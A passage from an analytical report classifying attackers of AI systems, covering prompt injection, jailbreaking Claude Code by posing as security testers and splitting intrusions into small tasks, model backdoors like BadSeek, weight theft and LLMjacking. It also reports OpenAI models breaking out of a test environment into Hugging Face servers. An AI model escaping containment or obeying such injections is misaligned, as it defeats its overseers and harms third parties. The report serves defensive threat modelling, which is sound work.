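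The catalogue includes real attacks, such as the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but anyone who counted all 57 case studies as crimes would badly overestimate the problem. Rankings of danger need the same care, because an attack can deserve first place for the harm it could do, even if it has harmed few people. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP again ranked prompt injection first among risks to language model applications.

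The boundary between the two catalogues is also becoming less clear. The October version of ATT&CK added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese security news story *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). MITRE presents the new AI techniques as part of its coverage of recent adversary activity, so its February rating of prompt injection may already be out of date.

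### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of the research on adversarial machine learning concerns attackers who do mathematics. In a well-known attack on image classifiers, the attacker calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's loss. The attacker then makes this change:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the model's loss on the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and ε is a number small enough that a person won't notice the difference. Every pixel's value changes slightly in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient, or a similar model to estimate it.

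In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use much simpler tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a security company's AI detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

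Apruzzese and colleagues offer an economic explanation. Attackers choose the method that works for the least money and time, and someone who knows phishing well may need no mathematics. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their own expertise, using 320 and 608 queries respectively. Yet of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none included the attacker's time.

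A real attacker also has to get past more than a model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that each combine machine learning with other methods, and it doesn't give an immediate answer that an attacker could learn from. Still, Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they "cannot prove" their claim yet. An attacker who used gradients successfully might never appear in an incident database.

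Recent evidence mostly supports them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese's claim that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, so it isn't an independent finding. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) discusses an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. People who plant injections on web pages mostly copy well-known phrases. One lab guessed on a very large scale, trying over 12,000 techniques to extract Claude's hidden reasoning.

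The title is no longer literally true, though. Training a model requires computing gradients, so every company that trains on harvested answers and every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals computes them. They use gradients to adjust the model's weights, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues were writing about attackers who disguise an input. The original finding can therefore stand, but it would be wrong to conclude that real attackers avoid advanced methods.

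The economic argument has held up better than the slogan. Alibaba's reported 151 million exchanges with Claude make sense only because a strong model is so valuable. Advanced methods can also become cheap, as editing out a model's refusals did once the free program Heretic automated it.

### Old methods around new targets

People who attack AI systems still rely heavily on ordinary crime. Scrapers' proxy services use fake accounts, stolen cards and stolen API keys, and phishers have started adding prompt injections to their emails. Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker who already has access to a system's computers will often find a conventional attack on its AI component more practical than a mathematical one.

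Some attackers hide malware inside model files. Many developers have shared models in Pickle, a format for storing data from the Python programming language. Loading a Pickle file can run code inside it, so a file that looks like a model can take control of the computer that opens it. Smith and Ingram report that investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others exploiting the same weakness were still there a year later. The website had added protections in the meantime.

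Malicious code in a model file attacks the computer as soon as someone loads the file, and the model may still work well. A backdoor in the weights, which can arrive in the same download, changes only the model's answers. The code is easier to deal with because a format that stored only numbers would have no place for it. Such a format could still carry a backdoor, since a backdoor consists of numbers.

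Updates don't always protect developers. Newer versions of Keras, a popular library for building models, have a safe mode that blocks code hidden in a model file. But to remain compatible with older models, Keras still loads files from earlier versions in the old, unsafe way. An attacker can exploit this by making a malicious file look like it came from an earlier version.

PyTorch, another widely used AI library, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept in their own collection. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public collection, and the standard installation program gave that one priority. The malicious package copied usernames, settings and files from the computers of people who installed it. Smith and Ingram describe the method as "dependency confusion", which works on any kind of software.

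The same kind of criminal can now also spread malware through AI agents. The security company Trellix reports that attackers used OpenClaw's registry of add-ons to spread a program called NovaStealer. They told users that something needed fixing, then persuaded them to paste in a command or install a fake companion tool. Because the attack deceived people, making the agent's model more resistant to prompt injection would not have prevented it.

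### Attacks made with AI

News about "AI attacks" is often about people who use a model to attack something else, rather than people who attack a model. The two can overlap, because a criminal may have to jailbreak a model to use it for a break-in. But the victim of the break-in may not use AI at all, and usually needs conventional defences.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which described the distillation campaigns, covers seven areas of harm. Only distillation is mainly an attack on an AI system. The other six, which include hacking, fraud and surveillance, mostly concern harm to people and organisations outside Anthropic.

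An operator whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude throughout a campaign against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The methods were familiar: phishing, stolen passwords and hijacking hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware. AI mainly made the work faster. When a security product detected the operator's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected.

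Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters worked in a similar way. One of them collected 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. In one break-in, an attacker used a single stolen developer token (a kind of digital key) to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The sequence of entry, movement and theft was the same as before, but the victim had much less time to react.

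Attacks on AI are only a minor part of these cases. The criminals stole companies' AI API keys and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic also lists prompt injection of OpenClaw and LiteLLM, both AI software, among the methods of opportunistic hackers, but gives no details of it in its account of ShinyHunters.

Anthropic sees only how people use its own models, but the NCSC reached a similar conclusion from incidents in November. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes its finding that attackers could work more quickly, persistently and cheaply, though the weaknesses AI agents exploited were not new. The NCSC attributes the low cost partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Hackers are therefore buying from some of the same kinds of suppliers as scrapers, and they benefit when someone publishes a capable model without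 safeguards.

### Which actors have taken which roles

The next table rates the evidence for five kinds of threat actor in each of the four roles. "Observed" means there is public evidence that such an actor has tried the attack outside a laboratory, whether or not it worked or broke any law. "Demonstrated" means no such case is well established, but researchers have carried out the attack with an aim the actor would probably share. "Plausible" means only that the actor could have the motive and the access.

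| | Model poisoner | Prompt injector | Data scraper | Malicious fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Demonstrated: state media articles shifted a test model's answers | Demonstrated: EchoLeak could have exposed an organisation's files | Demonstrated: student models gained skills from a stronger model's answers | Demonstrated: OpenAI simulated an attacker with millions of dollars |
| Criminals | Demonstrated: a backdoor made an agent try to run an attacker's program | Observed: scam adverts, fake documentation and phishing emails | Observed: proxy services that pay with stolen cards | Demonstrated: researchers removed safeguards for about $50 |
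| Competitors and other businesses | Demonstrated: planted text made small models favour one company | Observed: buttons that put recommendations into an assistant's memory | Observed: campaigns that US developers attribute to Chinese AI companies | Observed: Venice.ai paid for an uncensored model |
| Activists and hobbyists | Observed: Nightshade and Poison Fountain | Observed: site owners' hidden messages to AI crawlers | Demonstrated: researchers extracted copyrighted books | Observed: uncensored models on Hugging Face |
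| Insiders | Demonstrated: researchers put poison directly into training data | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

The row for states contains no observed attacks, which may be due more to secrecy than to restraint. The first cell would change if investigators could prove that the Pravda network's operators meant to influence models. US agencies claim that the Chinese government probably knew about distillation, but that does not change the third cell, because knowing about a company's campaign is different from running one.

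Criminals are marked as observed for scraping because of the services they provide to others. They may also count as observed for fine-tuning, but the criminal chatbots that researchers have analyzed mostly relied on jailbreaks or on models others had already altered.

Insiders have the least need for three of the roles because they have the best access. An employee who can copy a model's weights gains little by sending it a million questions, and one who can open confidential files doesn't have to trick an assistant into fetching them.

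## Which attackers do the four roles leave out, and how are the roles combined?

The four roles don't cover everyone who attacks an AI system. A user may use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards, and a criminal may disguise a file so that a classifier mislabels it. Others steal the weights, run models on someone else's account, or try to make a service slow and expensive. Each of these attackers should have a separate role if they have a kind of access that the four roles don't cover, or if stopping them takes a different defence.

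### Jailbreakers

Like a scraper, a jailbreaker only sends queries. Like an injector, they change the context but not the weights, and like a malicious fine-tuner, they want help that the model would normally refuse. But the jailbreaker is also the user the model is serving.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case from September 2025. A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split each break-in into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful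 intrusions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The jailbreaker needs a separate role because defences against injectors are little help here. Those defences restrict what a stranger's text can do, but the spies were giving orders to their own agent. The developer has to judge what the user intends, and honest users can look just like attackers. The spies got past one company's safeguards with a false story, but when Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in July, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers.

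### Evasion attackers

An evasion attacker alters an input so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber added text from a computer game to malicious files, and Cylance, a machine-learning antivirus product, then rated most of them as safe. The added text did nothing when the files ran, so they were as harmful as before.

Real attackers do this too, including some of the phishers Apruzzese and colleagues studied and the Russian-linked operator whose AI agents kept rebuilding malware.

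For a company whose main AI system is a spam filter or a malware scanner, the evasion attacker belongs at the top of the list. With language models, evasion is usually one step in another attack. EchoLeak's researchers had to evade a classifier before their injection could reach Copilot. The scammer who hid 24 injections in an advert was using them for evasion, to get the advert approved by an AI reviewer. A company that runs an assistant can therefore cover evasion when it plans for prompt injection.

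### Weight thieves

A weight thief copies the model itself and can then do anything people can do with an open-weight model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Neither required hacking into the developer. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and someone soon posted them online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

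Future thieves of model weights may have to work much harder. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building that holds them, and sorts operations into five levels of capability. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces RAND's definitions.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attacker |
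|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | A major criminal group or a disgruntled employee |
| 4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency |
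| 5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | A leading state, on its most important operations |

The levels describe operations, so one state could mount a level 4 operation against one company and a level 5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. It matches each level of attack with a level of security, so a developer can specify which attackers its defences should stop. A company could probably secure itself against level 3 attacks and still operate much like a normal company. For levels 4 and 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, some of which a company may be unable to arrange without government help.

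Insiders fit this scale awkwardly because it is based mainly on money and staff and can easily understate the access they already have. RAND puts them at level 3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal group, even though an insider may have no budget. The people who leaked the LLaMA and Mistral models already had access and probably spent almost nothing.

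Some thieves want the developer's ideas more than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, and warn that a short conversation can reveal such a technique. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge is unproven and the complaint gives no motive, but a microphone could record ideas discussed in a meeting and could not copy terabytes of weights.

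The weight thief also deserves a separate role. RAND includes distillation in its list because it defines theft broadly enough to cover mimicry. For planning a defence, it is better to separate weight theft from distillation, because closing a scraper's accounts does not protect the computers where the weights are stored.

### Thieves of computing access

Some criminals want to use a model at someone else's expense. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that the company calls Storm-2139. Its members found customers' login details exposed in public sources and used them to get into AI accounts. They got around the services' safeguards and resold access, along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. Some members wrote the tools for this, others sold them, and the buyers made the images.

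Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking. Morin (2026) reports in *LLMjacking* that it had become an organised trade by early 2026. Sellers scanned the internet for unprotected AI servers, tested what each could do, and sold access for PayPal or cryptocurrency payments. Thieves also get access through malware on customers' computers, which, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*, copies session tokens, the small files that keep a person logged in. A thief who reuses a token doesn't need the password or the code sent to the owner's phone. One collection published in August 2026 came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Morin's employer and Okta both sell protection against stolen logins, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger.

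This thief doesn't need a separate role, because the model works normally, the account's owner gets the bill, and the defences are the same as for any online account, such as keys that expire quickly and alerts for unusual spending. The thief matters mostly for supplying access to jailbreakers and scrapers.

Stolen access is more serious when the developer has withheld a model from the public. In April 2026, members of a private Discord group began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

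Despite the headline, the report describes people using the model, not copying its weights. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which would be impossible if the group had the weights. But the case weakens the argument for restricting access as a defence against scrapers, because the restriction depends on the security of every contractor and partner.

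### Attackers who cause outages or run up costs

In November 2023, OpenAI said a ChatGPT outage coincided with traffic resembling a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a service with requests. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. The same method works on a bank's website and requires no knowledge of AI.

A more specialised attacker makes each request expensive. Kiribuchi and colleagues call this an energy-latency attack, and match it to an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue called "Cost Harvesting". The cost of answering is roughly:

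number of requests × tokens per answer × price per token

At half a cent per thousand tokens, 10,000 answers of 200 tokens cost $10. If the attacker can get the model to write 100,000 tokens each time, the same number of answers costs $5,000. An attacker using their own account would pay that bill themselves, so they need a free service, a stolen account or somebody else's agent. The page with instructions for AI readers to write "cabbage" five million times was an attempt to exploit other people's agents.

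The attacker therefore reaches the model as an ordinary user, an account thief or an injector, and doesn't need a separate role. Limits on requests and answer length help in all three cases.

### Attackers who combine roles

One attacker can play several roles in the same operation. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, while MiniMax was collecting Claude's answers in late 2025, it also used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies mention this in one sentence and don't explain it. MiniMax may have wanted answers it could train on without teaching its own model to call itself Claude. Since MiniMax was the user, this was direct injection, and closer to jailbreaking than to an attack on somebody else's assistant.

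Other combinations pair a weight thief with one of the four roles. A thief with a closed model's weights could remove its refusals, as a malicious fine-tuner does with an open-weight model. Poisoning can also come before the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an adversary might poison training data so that a company's own AI tools gather its secrets when they encounter a trigger. They report that security staff at leading AI companies consider this a growing concern, but describe it as an emerging risk.

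A malicious fine-tuner becomes a poisoner by publishing an altered model for others to use. In July 2023, researchers at the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, a version of the open-weight model GPT-J that they had edited to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name very similar to that of the original developer, EleutherAI. The edited model scored about as well as the original on a standard test. The edit planted a falsehood that needed no secret trigger, so PoisonGPT was not a backdoor, although it is often cited as one.

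Later demonstrations had targets more useful to an attacker. In early 2025, the programmer Shrivu Shankar released BadSeek, a modified version of one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. When it wrote web pages, it added a link to an outside script. A developer who used those pages without reading the code could have exposed visitors to whatever the script did.

An altered model can spread widely because people compress, combine and retrain the models they download. A few accounts produce many of the compressed copies, so a backdoor added by one of those accounts could reach many users who had checked only the original. Further training might not remove the backdoor, as Hu and colleagues found with their 4-billion-weight agent.

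### Can an injected agent poison a model?

An injector might also poison a model through someone else's agent. If an agent writes comments or publishes code for its user, a hidden instruction could make it include certain text in everything it posts. A developer's crawler could later collect that text for training.

Public evidence covers only parts of this route. Injected instructions are already in Common Crawl, which developers train on, but Khodayari and colleagues didn't trace any of them to an injected agent. The false notes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments went into an agent's memory, not a training set. A developer would find it hard to tell whether the whole sequence had happened, since the planted passage could look like any other text an agent had written.

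Distillation is a shorter route. Suppose one of the customers whose requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude had an agent that obeyed an injection. If Moonshot saved the exchange, the record would contain the injected instruction and an example of a model following it. A student model trained on many such exchanges might learn to obey injections more readily.

### Four ways to sort the same attack

The Storm-2139 case looks different depending on how an investigator sorts it.

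| Sorted by | What the record would contain | Decision it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Jailbreaking through stolen accounts | Which part of the system to defend |
| Technique | Exposed login details, a proxy server and tools for bypassing safeguards | What to test and which traces to look for |
| Objective | Misuse of a restricted service | Which losses to prevent first |
| Threat actor | A named group with members in several countries | Whom to sue, prosecute or sanction |

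Roles are the best starting point for deciding what to defend. A company that rents a model through an API can leave most of the defense against poisoners and weight thieves to the provider and concentrate on injections and stolen API keys. Its engineers then need a list of attack techniques, because they can't tell from the label "prompt injector" whether to test a calendar invitation or an image.

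Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST, which sorts attacks by objective, has separate entries for "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs", although these are identical attacks with different aims. The second entry adds little for an engineer who has to fix the flaw. It might be more useful to a hospital manager, because the same hidden instruction could make a system reveal patients' records or summarize them falsely, and the hospital would need a different plan for each.

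Deterring attackers requires identifying them. After Microsoft sued, a court let it seize a website that Storm-2139 relied on, and suspected members began blaming one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft calls this a powerful deterrent. It may have deterred that group, but a year later Morin described a flourishing market in stolen access, so the lawsuit doesn't seem to have deterred the trade as a whole.

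Names can also make a record look more certain than the evidence supports. Anthropic describes the spies who used Claude Code as state-sponsored, while MITRE more cautiously calls them a "likely China nexus espionage actor". In another case there may be no human attacker to name. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers. Investigators can describe how the models got in, but a threat of prosecution could only influence the people who build and test the models.

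All four kinds of information are useful in an incident report if they are kept separate. MITRE's entry on the espionage campaign does this fairly well, listing the suspected actor, the date, the kinds of victim and the methods. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, combines the distillation accusations with an unrelated accident in which Anthropic published 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Its explanation of why it counts as an incident also mentions military use of Claude, which is unrelated to either event.
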